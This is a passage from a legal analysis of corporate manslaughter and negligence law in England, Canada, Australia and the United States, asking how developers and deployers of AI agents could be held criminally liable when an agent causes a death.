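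Public bodies have some exemptions, including one for public policy decisions, such as how to allocate public money. An NHS trust that replaced night nurses with an AI agent to save money might try to rely on that exemption. It would probably fail, because negligence law distinguishes policy from day-to-day operations, and supervising a machine on a ward seems operational.

A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected" of it in the circumstances. Judges often explain this to juries in the language of *Adomako*, so the standard is about as high as it is for an individual. Section 8 of the Act gives the jury a list of matters to weigh:

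- whether the organisation broke health and safety law, and how seriously
- how great a risk of death this created
- how far attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure
- any health and safety guidance that relates to the breach.

The jury can also consider anything else it thinks relevant, such as an earlier near miss, cost cutting, or a failure to follow the organisation's own written procedures.

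Prosecutors do not have to prove that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, although they would have to against an individual. The CPS reasons that a company is inanimate and so cannot foresee anything. Evidence that the risk was obvious to people inside the company, or should have been, still helps the prosecution. Under *Rose*, by contrast, a jury cannot convict an individual on the basis of what a proper check would have revealed.

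The way senior management ran the organisation must be a substantial element in the breach. Senior management is defined almost as it is in the 2026 senior manager rule. "Substantial" means more than trivial and less than total. Senior managers' own failings need not be gross. Prosecutors can add together the failings of several people, which the Court of Appeal had refused to allow after Southall. But the organisation is not guilty if all the failings were at a junior level.

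Finally, the breach must have contributed more than minimally to the death. If the breach was a failure to act, prosecutors must prove that the victim would otherwise have survived, or at least would not have died at that time or in those circumstances.

The punishment is a fine. Sentencing guidelines in force since February 2016 set a range of £180,000 to £20 million, depending partly on the organisation's size, and Kingsley Napley notes that courts should consider going outside the range for very large organisations. A court can also order a convicted organisation to publicise its conviction or to fix what caused the death. By 2017 no court had ordered an organisation to fix the cause, but such an order could be useful against an AI developer, whose faulty agent might be running in hundreds of other places.

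### The companies convicted so far

In February 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical became the first company convicted under the Act. Alexander Wright, a 27-year-old geologist, died when the unsupported pit where he was taking soil samples collapsed and buried him. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017), a table of prosecutions, records that the company had eight employees and had ignored earlier advice about unsupported pits from the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator. The judge fined the company £385,000, more than its turnover in 2007, and gave it ten years to pay. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine and accepted that a fine for this offence might put a company out of business.

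Cotswold Geotechnical had only one director, who was on site shortly before the accident. Prosecutors might well have secured a conviction against the company under the identification doctrine, so the case did little to show what the new Act could do.

Convictions under the Act have been rare, but prosecutors win a much larger share of their cases than they did under the old law. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, reports that under the old law prosecutors indicted 30 companies and convicted eight, all of them small. Holder (2024), in *Deadly oversight*, obtained Crown Prosecution Service figures showing that courts in England and Wales had concluded 43 cases under the Act by June 2024, with 32 guilty verdicts. The conviction rate has risen from 27 to 74 per cent. At least three more organisations have since pleaded guilty: the governing body UK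 Athletics, a children's nursery, and a guttering firm. Spencer, in *The impact of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, reports that trade union researchers found no recorded prosecutions in Scotland.

The offence has led to about three cases a year, well below predictions. The government expected 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, and campaigners expected around 45.

Nearly all the convicted companies have been small or medium-sized. Northumbria University listed 25 convictions by mid-2017 and counted only one of those companies, CAV Aerospace, as large. These five cases show the range:

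| Company | Year of conviction | Employees | Fine for corporate manslaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotswold Geotechnical | 2011 | 8 | £385,000 |
| Lion Steel | 2012 | about 140 | £480,000 |
| CAV Aerospace | 2015 | about 460 | £600,000 |
| Baldwins Crane Hire | 2015 | about 180 | £700,000 |
| SR and RJ Brown | 2017 | 13 | £300,000 |

Holder, who campaigned for a tougher law, argues that the Act catches only "business minnows". Two parliamentary committees had warned of this risk before the Act passed. In their example, very senior managers at a factory cause a death there. If the factory were the company's only one, the company would be liable, but if it were one of ten, the company might escape liability because those managers might not be running a "substantial part" of its activities.

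Roper accepts that there have been few cases but attributes this mainly to the complicated way the authorities enforce the law, not to the senior management requirement. She also points out that Parliament designed the Act mainly for deaths at work, with disasters as a secondary concern. The acquittals up to 2017 give her some support, because none of them clearly depended on whether a manager was senior enough. MNS Mining, for example, was tried after four miners drowned in the Swansea Valley in 2011. Its mine manager was plainly senior, but the jury was apparently not convinced that he had skipped a safety inspection, and acquitted both him and the company.

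That evidence is weaker than it looks. Prosecutors who expect to lose on the senior management requirement will not bring the case, so those cases never appear among the acquittals. Guilty pleas (16 of the first 25 convictions) don't test the requirement either. Holder is right about which companies get convicted, but nobody has counted the large companies that prosecutors investigated and decided not to charge. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much of the pattern is due to the requirement.

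The CAV Aerospace case shows how prosecutors can convict a larger company. A stack of metal billets crushed a warehouse worker at one of the company's subsidiaries. Managers there had warned the parent company's senior management about the stacks several times in three years, and a safety consultant had warned the chief executive. The company had rejected some obvious solutions because of their cost. Unlike P&O's directors, its senior managers could not argue that nobody had told them about the danger.

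### The failed NHS cases

The first prosecution of a large public body, Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, failed. The trust went on trial in January 2016 over the death of a woman who had haemorrhaged after a caesarean section. The prosecution argued that if either of two anaesthetists had been grossly negligent, the trust must have employed someone it knew, or should have known, was not suitably qualified. After two weeks of evidence, the judge ruled that there was no case to answer and cleared the one anaesthetist on trial. He accepted that the woman should not have died but found no systemic failures.

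The problem was that the prosecution had tried to build a case against the trust from one doctor's mistakes, not that the trust was too large. The CPS now cites a pre-trial ruling from 2015 as a warning that a one-off failure may not be enough. A single bad decision by an AI agent would raise the same difficulty unless prosecutors could connect it to how the company tested, released or supervised its agents.

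A second NHS trial, over the death of a patient in a mental health unit at Goodmayes Hospital in London, ended on 9 June 2025, according to Doughty Street Chambers. The jury acquitted North East London NHS Foundation Trust of corporate manslaughter but convicted it of a health and safety offence.

### Grenfell Tower

The most important test of the Act is likely to be the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in a west London block of flats on 14 June 2017. A public inquiry found that the fire was avoidable. The Metropolitan Police announced on 30 September 2026 that they had given prosecutors their full case files, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* lists corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, health and safety offences,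 fraud and misconduct in public office among the possible charges. The CPS has promised to decide on charges before the tenth anniversary in June 2027. It had not announced any by early December 2026.

The files cover large organisations as well as small ones. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) names the housing ministry and the local council, Kensington and Chelsea. Either could argue that some of its decisions fall under the exemption for public policy. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect difficulty because there are many potential defendants, with complex chains of responsibility between them. Deaths caused by AI agents may involve similar chains, running from the company that trained a model to those that built an agent on it, installed the agent and used it.

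### Whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger

No court has applied the Act to a death caused by an AI agent, but courts have applied it to deaths caused by automated machines. In January 2022 a court convicted Deco-Pak, a garden supplies company, after a robotic packing arm crushed Andrew Tibbott while he was cleaning a sensor. Within weeks of installing the packing line, the company had bypassed the safety fence and a system that cut the power when anyone stepped inside. The machine's suppliers had repeatedly warned senior management. The court fined the company £700,000 and sentenced its owner to five years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter.

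An earlier case is closer to that of a developer whose product kills someone it has never dealt with. In 2010 an electric gate trapped and killed a six-year-old girl outside her home. The installer, Cheshire Gates & Automation, had in effect overridden a safety programme that would have prevented the accident, and its director and employee had not read the instruction manuals. The company pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter, so no court had to analyse its duty to the child, but the result fits the ordinary law of negligence. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932, manufacturers have owed a duty to consumers who did not buy from them, and courts have extended the principle to bystanders whom a dangerous product could foreseeably injure.

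On the same reasoning, a developer that sells an agent to drive vehicles or prescribe drugs almost certainly owes a duty to the pedestrians or patients it could kill. The duty is less certain for the developer of a general-purpose model that another company turns into a medical agent. That developer might argue that it did not know of the use and could not control it, though this argument would be weaker if it had advertised the model to hospitals. The developer would also have a better defence if a user had deliberately set the agent to kill, because negligence law seldom makes one person responsible for another's intentional crime.

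### Unpredictable behaviour as a gross breach

Developers can often say truthfully that nobody predicted what their agent did, but this helps a company less than an individual, because the jury has to decide what could reasonably have been expected of the company. A developer that knew at release that its agent sometimes behaved unpredictably knew that it would make mistakes, even if it didn't know which ones. The developer could have limited the harm by capping the doses the agent can order, requiring a person to approve dangerous actions, trying the agent at a few sites first, and withdrawing it after a near miss. Releasing an agent to handle lethal drugs with few of these precautions could be a gross breach, even if nobody could have predicted the fatal error.

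All agents built on language models are unpredictable to some extent, so a developer's knowing this cannot be enough for guilt. As Gless and colleagues argued about robots in general, the fault has to lie in neglecting reasonable precautions. What is reasonable depends on how dangerous the task is, how much good the agent does, and how much the precautions would cost. A developer that had tested its agent thoroughly, limited what the agent could do and responded to every warning would have a good defence if the agent killed someone through an error that none of this had revealed.

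It could also be hard to prove what standard the company should have met. The CPS advises prosecutors to compare a company's conduct with published guidance and the recognised standards of its industry. For a new kind of agent, there may be little guidance, and developers may have written much of it themselves. If most developers release agents after brief testing, an expert witness will find it harder to explain why one of them fell far below the standard. But common practice is not conclusive in negligence law, and a jury could decide that a whole industry was careless.

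Ignorance protects a company less than it protects an individual. If a developer stops recording dangerous faults, or keeps the records from the people who approve releases, those people might each escape conviction under *Rose* because none of them knew about the danger. The jury can still treat that practice as evidence against the company under section 8.

### Senior management and causation in an AI company

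The chief executive of an AI company is part of its senior management, and so are the people who run its research, product and safety work if those are substantial parts of the business. The definition could also cover members of a committee that decides which models to release. An engineer who trains or tests one model would rarely qualify. Prosecutors may find it easier to show that someone belongs to senior management in a specialist AI company, where one agent might be half the business, than in a conglomerate with hundreds of products. The committees' example of the ten factories applies almost exactly to the conglomerate.

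Companies may also let AI agents manage some of their work. An agent cannot be part of senior management, because the Act defines senior management as "persons" who play significant roles. But delegating management to an agent is a decision about how to organise the company's activities, and whoever made that decision for a substantial part of the business would count as senior management.

Prosecutors will find causation easier to prove if they can point to a missing limit than if they argue that the developer should have trained the agent more carefully. An agent may behave differently in reruns of the same situation, so it is hard to be sure that better training would have prevented one particular act. A hard cap on doses, for example, would have blocked an overdose whatever the agent decided.

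More than one company can be guilty over the same death. In 2017 a court convicted two companies together for the first time, Ozdil Investments and Koseoglu Metal Works. Ozdil owned a warehouse and had hired Koseoglu, which had no roofing experience, to repair the roof. A developer and a deployer could both be guilty if each had committed a gross breach that contributed to the death. Their defences would often conflict, since each would have a reason to blame the other.

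### Trying a foreign developer

The Act applies to companies "wherever incorporated", and a court can try one if the victim suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom, regardless of where the breach happened. An American developer whose agent killed a patient in Leeds could therefore stand trial even if its staff had designed, tested and released the agent in California. The Act would not cover a British developer whose agent killed a patient in California.

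A prosecutor would have to choose which company in the developer's group to charge. A British subsidiary that only sells subscriptions may have had nothing to do with testing, while the foreign parent that did the testing may have no assets in Britain. Courts normally base a fine only on the convicted company's resources, though in exceptional cases they can consider those of a linked company. Nobody can arrest or extradite a company, but a court can convict it in its absence, as happened to Bilston Skips in 2016. Collecting a fine from a developer with no property in Britain would be much harder.

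### What the senior manager rule adds

Section 20 of the Act abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies. According to the official note on that section, prosecutions for corporate manslaughter "will in future fall under this legislation", so the 2026 senior manager rule probably cannot make a company guilty of gross negligence manslaughter. Kingsley Napley nevertheless suggests the rule as an alternative where corporate manslaughter would be hard to prove.

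Even if courts accept that route, it would seldom be easier. Prosecutors would still have to prove gross negligence manslaughter against one senior manager, and if they could, they could usually also show that senior management was a substantial element in a gross breach by the company. The route would matter most where a senior manager made one terrible mistake in an otherwise well-run company. It would be less useful against a foreign developer whose managers acted entirely abroad, because the senior manager rule has an exception for conduct wholly outside the United Kingdom, while the 2007 Act's reach depends only on where the harm occurred.

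### Directors and managers under health and safety law

Individuals cannot commit corporate manslaughter, so prosecutors who want to convict a director usually turn to the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974. Under that Act, prosecutors only have to prove that the employer exposed people to a risk, not that the risk caused a death. The employer then has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

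Once the company has committed such an offence, section 37 makes a director, manager or similar officer guilty as well if they consented to it, connived at it, or caused it by neglect. The CPS gives the example of directors who know essential safety equipment is needed and fail to provide it. In *R v P Ltd* (2007) the Court of Appeal held that an officer who did not know about a danger may still be guilty through neglect if the circumstances should have prompted them to check. This gives prosecutors a way round *Rose*, although the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Courts have limited section 37 to people with real authority over how the company runs. Section 7, which requires every employee to take reasonable care for others' safety, applies to junior staff, but prosecutors rarely use it.

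These charges have produced more convictions of individuals than manslaughter has. In the first 25 corporate manslaughter convictions, courts convicted a director of a health and safety offence in ten cases, and a director or manager of gross negligence manslaughter in only two. In one of the ten, the technical director of Pyranha Mouldings, a kayak manufacturer, had designed an industrial oven in which an employee died. He received a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a £25,000 fine. An engineering executive who designed a dangerous AI agent for use in the company's own business could face a similar charge.

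Companies can also protect their directors by pleading guilty. Prosecutors charged individuals with gross negligence manslaughter in 13 of the 25 cases, but often dropped the charges. In the Lion Steel case, where an employee had fallen through a factory roof, they dropped the remaining charges against the directors in return for the company's guilty plea. Holder objects that a law aimed at the business leaves the people who run it unpunished. But some do go to prison. After two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed at Greenfeeds, a senior manager was sentenced to 13 years for gross negligence manslaughter, and her husband, a director, to 20 months for breaking safety law.

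### The overnight dose under the 2007 Act

Both companies in the invented case qualify, and both owed the patient a duty, the hospital as the provider of care and the developer as the supplier of the agent. The evidence of gross breach by the developer is strong, because it released a medical agent that its own engineer had recorded exceeding dose limits, and prosecutors can now combine what the engineer knew with what the product manager decided. The developer's best defence is that the fault lay below senior management. If senior managers had required someone to read the log before release and the product manager ignored them, the company is probably not guilty. If they had set up a release process that never required it, the company may well be guilty. Senior management's role is easier to prove against the hospital, since the operations director personally approved running the agent with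 no nurse checking. The jury could also consider that a technician was able to switch off the alarm without the director finding out, but to convict, it would have to be sure that a nurse or a working alarm would have saved the patient. The hospital did not know about the agent's fault, so its breach is less clearly gross, and a conviction for exposing patients to risk under the 1974 Act is more likely. The operations director could then be guilty under section 37 of that Act for failing to check what protection remained, and the technician could be charged under section 7.

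## The Westray mine disaster, and the Canadian and Australian statutes on company fault

Canada rewrote its law on company negligence in 2004, after the Westray coal mine explosion and a prosecution that never reached a verdict. Australia's federal criminal code, passed in 1995, has its own rules for companies. Under both statutes, a court can combine what several employees did and treat it as the company's conduct. Only the Canadian statute also requires a senior person to have been badly at fault.

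### The explosion at Westray

On 9 May 1992, an explosion in the Westray mine at Plymouth, Nova Scotia, killed 26 miners. Justice Peter Richard led the public inquiry, whose findings appear in Nova Scotia Labour and Workforce Development's *The Westray Story*. He traced the ignition to sparks from the cutting bits of a mining machine. He concluded that the sparks would have faded harmlessly if ventilation, treatment of coal dust and training had been adequate.

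Methane seeps out of coal as miners cut it, and can explode when it makes up 5 to about 15 per cent of the air. A ventilation system has to carry the gas away, and Westray's was "grossly inadequate". Coal dust can explode too, so mines cover it with stone dust. At Westray, volunteers did this occasionally, on overtime after 12-hour shifts. In September 1991 the company had promised inspectors a plan for this work. On 29 April 1992 an inspector ordered the managers to clean up the coal dust immediately and produce the plan. He returned on 6 May, three days before the explosion, but did not follow up on his orders.

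The mine manager, Gerald Phillips, blamed the miners, who had taken risks under pressure to produce coal. Richard found that the explosion would have happened anyway. He also criticised two government departments, but his conclusions describe a "hierarchy" of responsibility with management at the top, starting with the chief executive. Westray's managers had received written orders about the dust, whereas nobody had warned the *Herald*'s captain.

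### A prosecution without a verdict

Provincial officials charged the mining company with 52 safety offences, according to OHS Insider's *20 years later a look back at the Westray mining tragedy*, but prosecutors dropped these charges to protect a criminal case. In 1993 the police charged the mine's owner, Curragh, together with Phillips and the underground manager, Roger Parry, with manslaughter and criminal negligence causing death. The trial opened in 1995. The judge stopped it within months because the prosecution had not disclosed all its evidence to the defence. Higher courts ordered a new trial because the judge had privately telephoned a senior official to ask for the lead prosecutor's removal. In 1998 prosecutors dropped the case because they no longer saw a realistic prospect of conviction. The engineers' union IFPTE notes in *30th Anniversary of the Westray Mine Explosion* (2022)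 that no one was ever held responsible for the deaths.

In *Hell's History*, an account of the United Steelworkers' long campaign over Westray, Sandborn (2018) calls this the "failure of the courts". It was a failure of procedure and evidence, and no court decided whether the identification doctrine would have protected Curragh. Canada's version of the doctrine was already wider than England's, because its Supreme Court had accepted in 1985 that a company could have several directing minds, including managers to whom the board had delegated real power. Phillips ran the mine and might well have qualified as one. Westray was therefore weaker evidence than the *Herald* trial for changing the attribution rule, but public anger over Westray got the rule changed. Richard had asked the federal government to study how to hold executives accountable, the steelworkers lobbied for a new law, and Bill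 C-45, widely known as the Westray bill, took effect in March 2004.

### How section 22.1 works

The bill added two attribution rules to the Criminal Code. Section 22.2 covers offences that require a state of mind such as intention or knowledge. It makes an organisation guilty if a senior officer, meaning at least partly to benefit it, takes part in the offence, directs others to commit it, or knows about it and fails to take all reasonable steps to stop it. Section 22.1 covers offences of negligence. After a death, the usual charge is criminal negligence causing death, which requires "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety. The prosecution has to prove three things:

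1. The organisation's representatives did something, or failed to do something, within the scope of their authority. As CIPPIC's *When AI Kills* sets out, representatives include directors, partners, employees, members, agents and contractors.
2. One representative committed the offence, or two or more did things that would have amounted to the offence if a single representative had done them all.
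3. The senior officer responsible for that part of the organisation's activities departed markedly from the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. If several senior officers were responsible, the court can judge them collectively.

A senior officer is someone who plays an important role in setting the organisation's policies or manages an important aspect of its activities. Directors, chief executives and chief financial officers always count.

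The Canadian government explained the second step using the example of a factory with three separate safety systems. If one worker turns off all three and someone dies, that worker has probably committed criminal negligence. If three workers each turn off one, each believing the other two are still on, perhaps none of them has. Section 22.1 treats the two situations alike when the defendant is the company. The Southall train comes close to this example. The section combines what people did, but does not mention combining what they knew.

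The third step prevents a company from being guilty merely because several junior employees made mistakes at the same time. It is also easier to satisfy than Britain's senior manager rule, because the senior officer need only have fallen well short in preventing the offence, not be guilty of it. Section 22.1 requires only a marked departure from proper care by the senior officer, while Canadian courts require a "marked and substantial" departure for criminal negligence itself.

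### Metron Construction

On Christmas Eve 2009, six workers were repairing balconies on a Toronto apartment block for Metron Construction when their suspended platform broke apart. Four fell to their deaths and a fifth was badly injured. The platform normally carried two people and had only two lifelines. The site supervisor, Fayzullo Fazilov, had let all six men onto the platform and was among the dead.

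Metron pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death, based on Fazilov's conduct. He was the representative who committed the offence and, as the company accepted, a senior officer. An English court would be very unlikely to call a site supervisor the directing mind of a construction company. The trial judge fined Metron C$200,000. Prosecutors, who had asked for C$1 million, appealed.

In 2013 the Ontario Court of Appeal raised Metron's fine to C$750,000. It held that the judge had relied too heavily on fines for breaches of safety regulations, which are less serious than criminal negligence, and that a company's ability to pay does not determine the amount. Metron had also argued that its guilt came from someone low in its management. The court replied that Parliament had meant companies to answer for the conduct and supervision of their representatives, so a company could not use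 the offender's rank to distance itself from the crime. The project manager, Vadim Kazenelson, was tried separately and sentenced to three and a half years in prison.

Metron pleaded guilty, so no judge had to decide how junior an employee can be and still count as a "senior officer". A site supervisor at a much larger builder might not qualify. Convictions under the 2004 law have been rare, so courts have had few chances to settle the question.

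### The Australian code

Australia's Criminal Code Act 1995 goes further on negligence, because it does not separately require fault by someone senior. Under section 12.4, a company can be negligent even if no individual employee, agent or officer was. The court looks at the company's conduct as a whole, adding together the conduct of any number of these people. The prosecution can prove negligence by showing that the harmful conduct was largely due to poor management or supervision, or to the lack of an adequate system for getting information to the people who needed it. A developer whose staff recorded a dangerous defect but had no reliable way of telling the people who approved releases would fit this description closely.

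For offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, the code treats a company as having the necessary fault if its "corporate culture" "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or if it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Corporate culture covers any attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it (quoted in Bant and Faugno, *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, 2024).

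The idea appeals to people who write about automated machines. Oh (2020), in *The Road to Realising Modern Vehicular Responsibility*, wants New Zealand to adopt it for the makers of driverless vehicles, alongside a new corporate manslaughter offence. But nearly thirty years after the code passed, Bant and Faugno found no case that a court had decided on the corporate culture provisions. The one prosecution under the provisions that went to trial ended before the jury could consider it, partly because the offence required dishonesty, which the provisions do not cover. In 2020 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended repealing the part about failing to create a culture of compliance, because it thought prosecutors should not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that such a culture did not exist. The concept has had more influence outside criminal trials, on the size of civil penalties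 and on decisions about who may hold a casino licence.

### Industrial manslaughter

The federal code is also limited to federal offences, and Australian prosecutors bring most homicide cases under state law. Most states have created an offence of *industrial manslaughter* for deaths at work, which a business or one of its officers commits by negligently causing the death of someone to whom it owes a safety duty. The maximum fine for a company is A$20 million in New South Wales, A$18 million in South Australia and A$10 million in Western Australia. It is roughly A$20 million in Victoria and roughly A$17 million in Queensland, which set their fines in penalty units that rise in value each year. An individual can receive up to 25 years in prison in New South Wales and Victoria, and up to 20 in the other three states.

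Victoria's first conviction came in 2024. Laith Hanna, the only director of the stonemasonry company LH Holding Management, had driven a forklift with a raised load on a slope. The forklift tipped over and killed a subcontractor. The company pleaded guilty, and the sentencing judge fined it A$1.3 million. Like Cotswold Geotechnical, the company was probably small enough to convict under the identification doctrine.

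### Deaths caused by robots and AI

*Corporate Manslaughter by Industrial Robots at Work* (Solaiman, 2016) examined how the identification doctrine would apply to deaths caused by robots in the Australian state of New South Wales, which then relied on common law manslaughter. Robots had killed at least 26 people in American workplaces over the previous 30 years, and in 2015 one crushed a 22-year-old worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany. Solaiman concluded that prosecutors could in theory identify defendants, but that in practice the doctrine would prevent them from convicting the employer.

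The reason is that companies divide up the work of warning staff about a robot's risks, training its operators, maintaining it and supervising its use. A failure in any of these jobs can breach the employer's duty, but the people who do them seldom count in law as the company itself. Solaiman cites the prosecution of AC Hatrick Chemicals in Victoria, where the court ordered an acquittal because a plant engineer and a plant manager were not the company's guiding mind. The court also found that neither had been grossly negligent, so a better attribution rule might not have changed the result. Solaiman's conclusion is now largely out of date for workplace deaths in New South Wales, because the state's safety legislation treats what employees do within their authority as the company's own conduct. That legislation has included industrial manslaughter since 2024.

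In Canada, CIPPIC, a technology law clinic, has applied section 22.1 to an imagined household android that tries to kill someone. It treats the android as a tool, so the company could be guilty if its senior officers departed markedly from proper care in designing, testing, supervising or deploying the system. CIPPIC supports this approach with a 2024 civil ruling in which a tribunal refused to treat Air Canada's chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The closest criminal precedent it cites is the case of Detour Gold, a mining company that pleaded guilty to criminal negligence after cyanide leaked during repairs and killed an employee. The company knew that its equipment used cyanide, but had not dealt properly with the danger of cyanide in forms other than gas. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by guarding against one known way an agent can cause harm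 and neglecting another.

The analogy is reasonable, but the Westray bill's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent bodily harm applies to anyone who directs how another *person* works. A deployer that instructs an AI agent is not directing a person. To prosecute the deployer for failing to act, prosecutors would need to find another duty, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. A bill that died in January 2025 would have created a more direct offence of making an AI system available while knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then happened. CIPPIC also warns that prosecutors might hold back for fear of discouraging innovation.

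### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, has proposed a way to attribute a guilty state of mind to a company without identifying a guilty individual. Under her theory of *systems intentionality*, a company's intentions and knowledge are visible in the systems, policies and practices it actually runs, whatever its written procedures say. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, compares a company with a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe means to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing and a helper secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the recipe produces pancakes, an observer can fairly conclude that the cook meant to make pancakes, and the cook has to show that it was a mistake.

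Two judges of Australia's High Court reasoned in a similar way in *Productivity Partners* (2024), a civil case under consumer law about a training college. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems.

Bant sees automation as a strong reason for the theory. Writing for ANZSOG, a school of government, she points out that an automated process may cause harm with little or no human involvement, so a court looking for a guilty employee may find nobody. The court can look at the process's default settings instead. Krook extends this to AI developers, arguing that a company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing has a reckless state of mind, though he accepts that the law would have to change before a court could convict on that basis.

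The theory fits AI agents less well than it fits Bant's own examples. She assumes that code "has no autonomy in decision-making", so that the settings show what the company chose. But an agent works out its own steps, and its developer may not have chosen, or even imagined, the one that kills someone. The systems the developer built around the agent would be better evidence of the developer's state of mind: which tests the agent had to pass, which failures would have stopped its release, and who read the reports of its mistakes.

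One objection is that a flawed system is not a state of mind. The Law Commission for England and Wales pointed out that a company has no natural mind, and doubted that the theory could prove the specific knowledge most offences require. In its example, a firm's head of customer relations knows that a debtor will not pay. The finance director does not know this, but knows that the firm cannot survive without the payment. The chair, unaware of the default, announces that the firm is sound. Combining their knowledge might show that the firm knew it was failing, but would hardly show that it meant to lie.

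Bant and Faugno agree about that example. On their account, an employee's knowledge counts only if it bears on that person's role in the system that produced the statement, and these three people were not working together on anything. They think the firm itself would have made the statement recklessly if it had set up its reporting so that bad news never reached the board. They also argue that a court can interpret the system from the outside, much as it interprets a contract, without having to guess at hidden thoughts. Bant's *Corporate Evil* (2024) rejects the familiar excuse that some harm was only "a problem with the system", because systems exist to serve a purpose.

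This reply is convincing when a system has caused the same harm for years, because the company could have changed it and did not. It is weaker for the first death caused by a new agent. A missing test might be a decision to save money or something that nobody thought of, and the system would look the same either way. Making the company prove that it was a mistake is also harder to justify in a homicide trial than in a consumer case. The Law Commission left the theory out of its 2022 reform options, but thought Parliament might try it in particular offences later. In *Reforming corporate criminal liability*, the barristers Medcroft and Sagan (2023) complained that the Commission had dismissed such models "summarily", although they match the way modern companies make decisions. Prosecutions for deaths caused by gross negligence mostly do not need the theory, since they do not require proof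 of a state of mind. It would matter more for an offence of recklessness like the one in Canada's failed AI bill.

### The overnight dose under section 22.1

In the invented hospital case, a Canadian prosecutor could combine the conduct of the people within each company and judge it as if one person had done it all. At the developer, one person who recorded that the agent exceeded dose limits and then released it anyway would probably have shown reckless disregard for patients' lives. The developer would object that section 22.1 combines conduct but not knowledge, so the engineer's awareness of the fault should not count against the product manager's decision. But writing the log entry was itself conduct. The prosecution would also have to show that a senior officer departed markedly from proper care. After *Metron*, that officer could be the product manager, if releasing this agent was an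 important part of the business, or otherwise whoever allowed releases without a check of the fault log. At the hospital, one person who switched off the alarm and removed the nurse would have left the patient with no independent protection. The operations director is clearly a senior officer, and approving the arrangement without finding out whether the alarm worked could be a marked departure. The hospital would still argue that both steps together fell short of reckless disregard because it did not know about the agent's fault. A prosecutor might respond by calling the developer the hospital's contractor, and so its representative, and adding the developer's conduct to the hospital's. That would be more plausible if the developer ran the agent for the hospital every night than if it had only sold it.

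## Pacific Gas and Electric, the San Bruno explosion and the Camp Fire

Canada's section 22.1 combines the actions of a company's people, whereas the American doctrine of collective knowledge combines what they knew. The English Court of Appeal refused to combine knowledge in this way after Southall. Prosecutors relied on the doctrine against Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to northern California, after one of its pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010. In 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, and PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The doctrine is narrower than its reputation suggests, because courts have seldom let juries combine employees' fault as well as their knowledge, and most serious crimes require both.

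### Bank of New England

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit decided in 1987. American banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough handed a teller at the same branch two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received their combined value of more than $10,000 in a single cash payment. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank on 31 counts.

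Failing to report was a crime only if it was "willful", meaning that the bank knew about the duty to report and intended to break the law. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew about the duty if any employee knew, in the course of their work, that the bank had to report such withdrawals. The judge also said that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B knew another and C a third, the bank knew all three.

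She also gave the jury two ways to find intent. The bank acted wilfully if one of its employees did, or if its failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide whether it was indifferent, the jury could look at how the bank had taught its staff the law, checked their compliance and carried out its policies.

The bank argued on appeal that these instructions allowed a jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeal court disagreed, holding that in a large bank the instruction was "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, so what a company knows about an operation is the total of what the people running it know. A company therefore cannot plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all the information and could see what it meant.

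Prosecutors may not have needed the doctrine to win. A memo had told branch managers and head tellers to report several transactions in one day if they totalled more than $10,000. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the court really upheld the conviction because of Murphy's guilt, under the ordinary rule of respondeat superior. They are lawyers at Covington & Burling, which advises companies, and their reading omits that the jury had acquitted Murphy of her own charges, and that the court also thought the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. But they are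 right that the case does not support a conviction on combined knowledge alone, because the jury also had to find a wilful employee or an indifferent organisation.

### The case against adding up knowledge

Science Applications International Corporation advised the US nuclear regulator on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials. It promised the regulator that it had no conflicts of interest while working for companies involved in that recycling. The government sued the company under the False Claims Act, a civil law against knowingly making false claims for public money. The trial judge told the jury to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information", and the jury found the company liable. The judgment was about $6.5 million.

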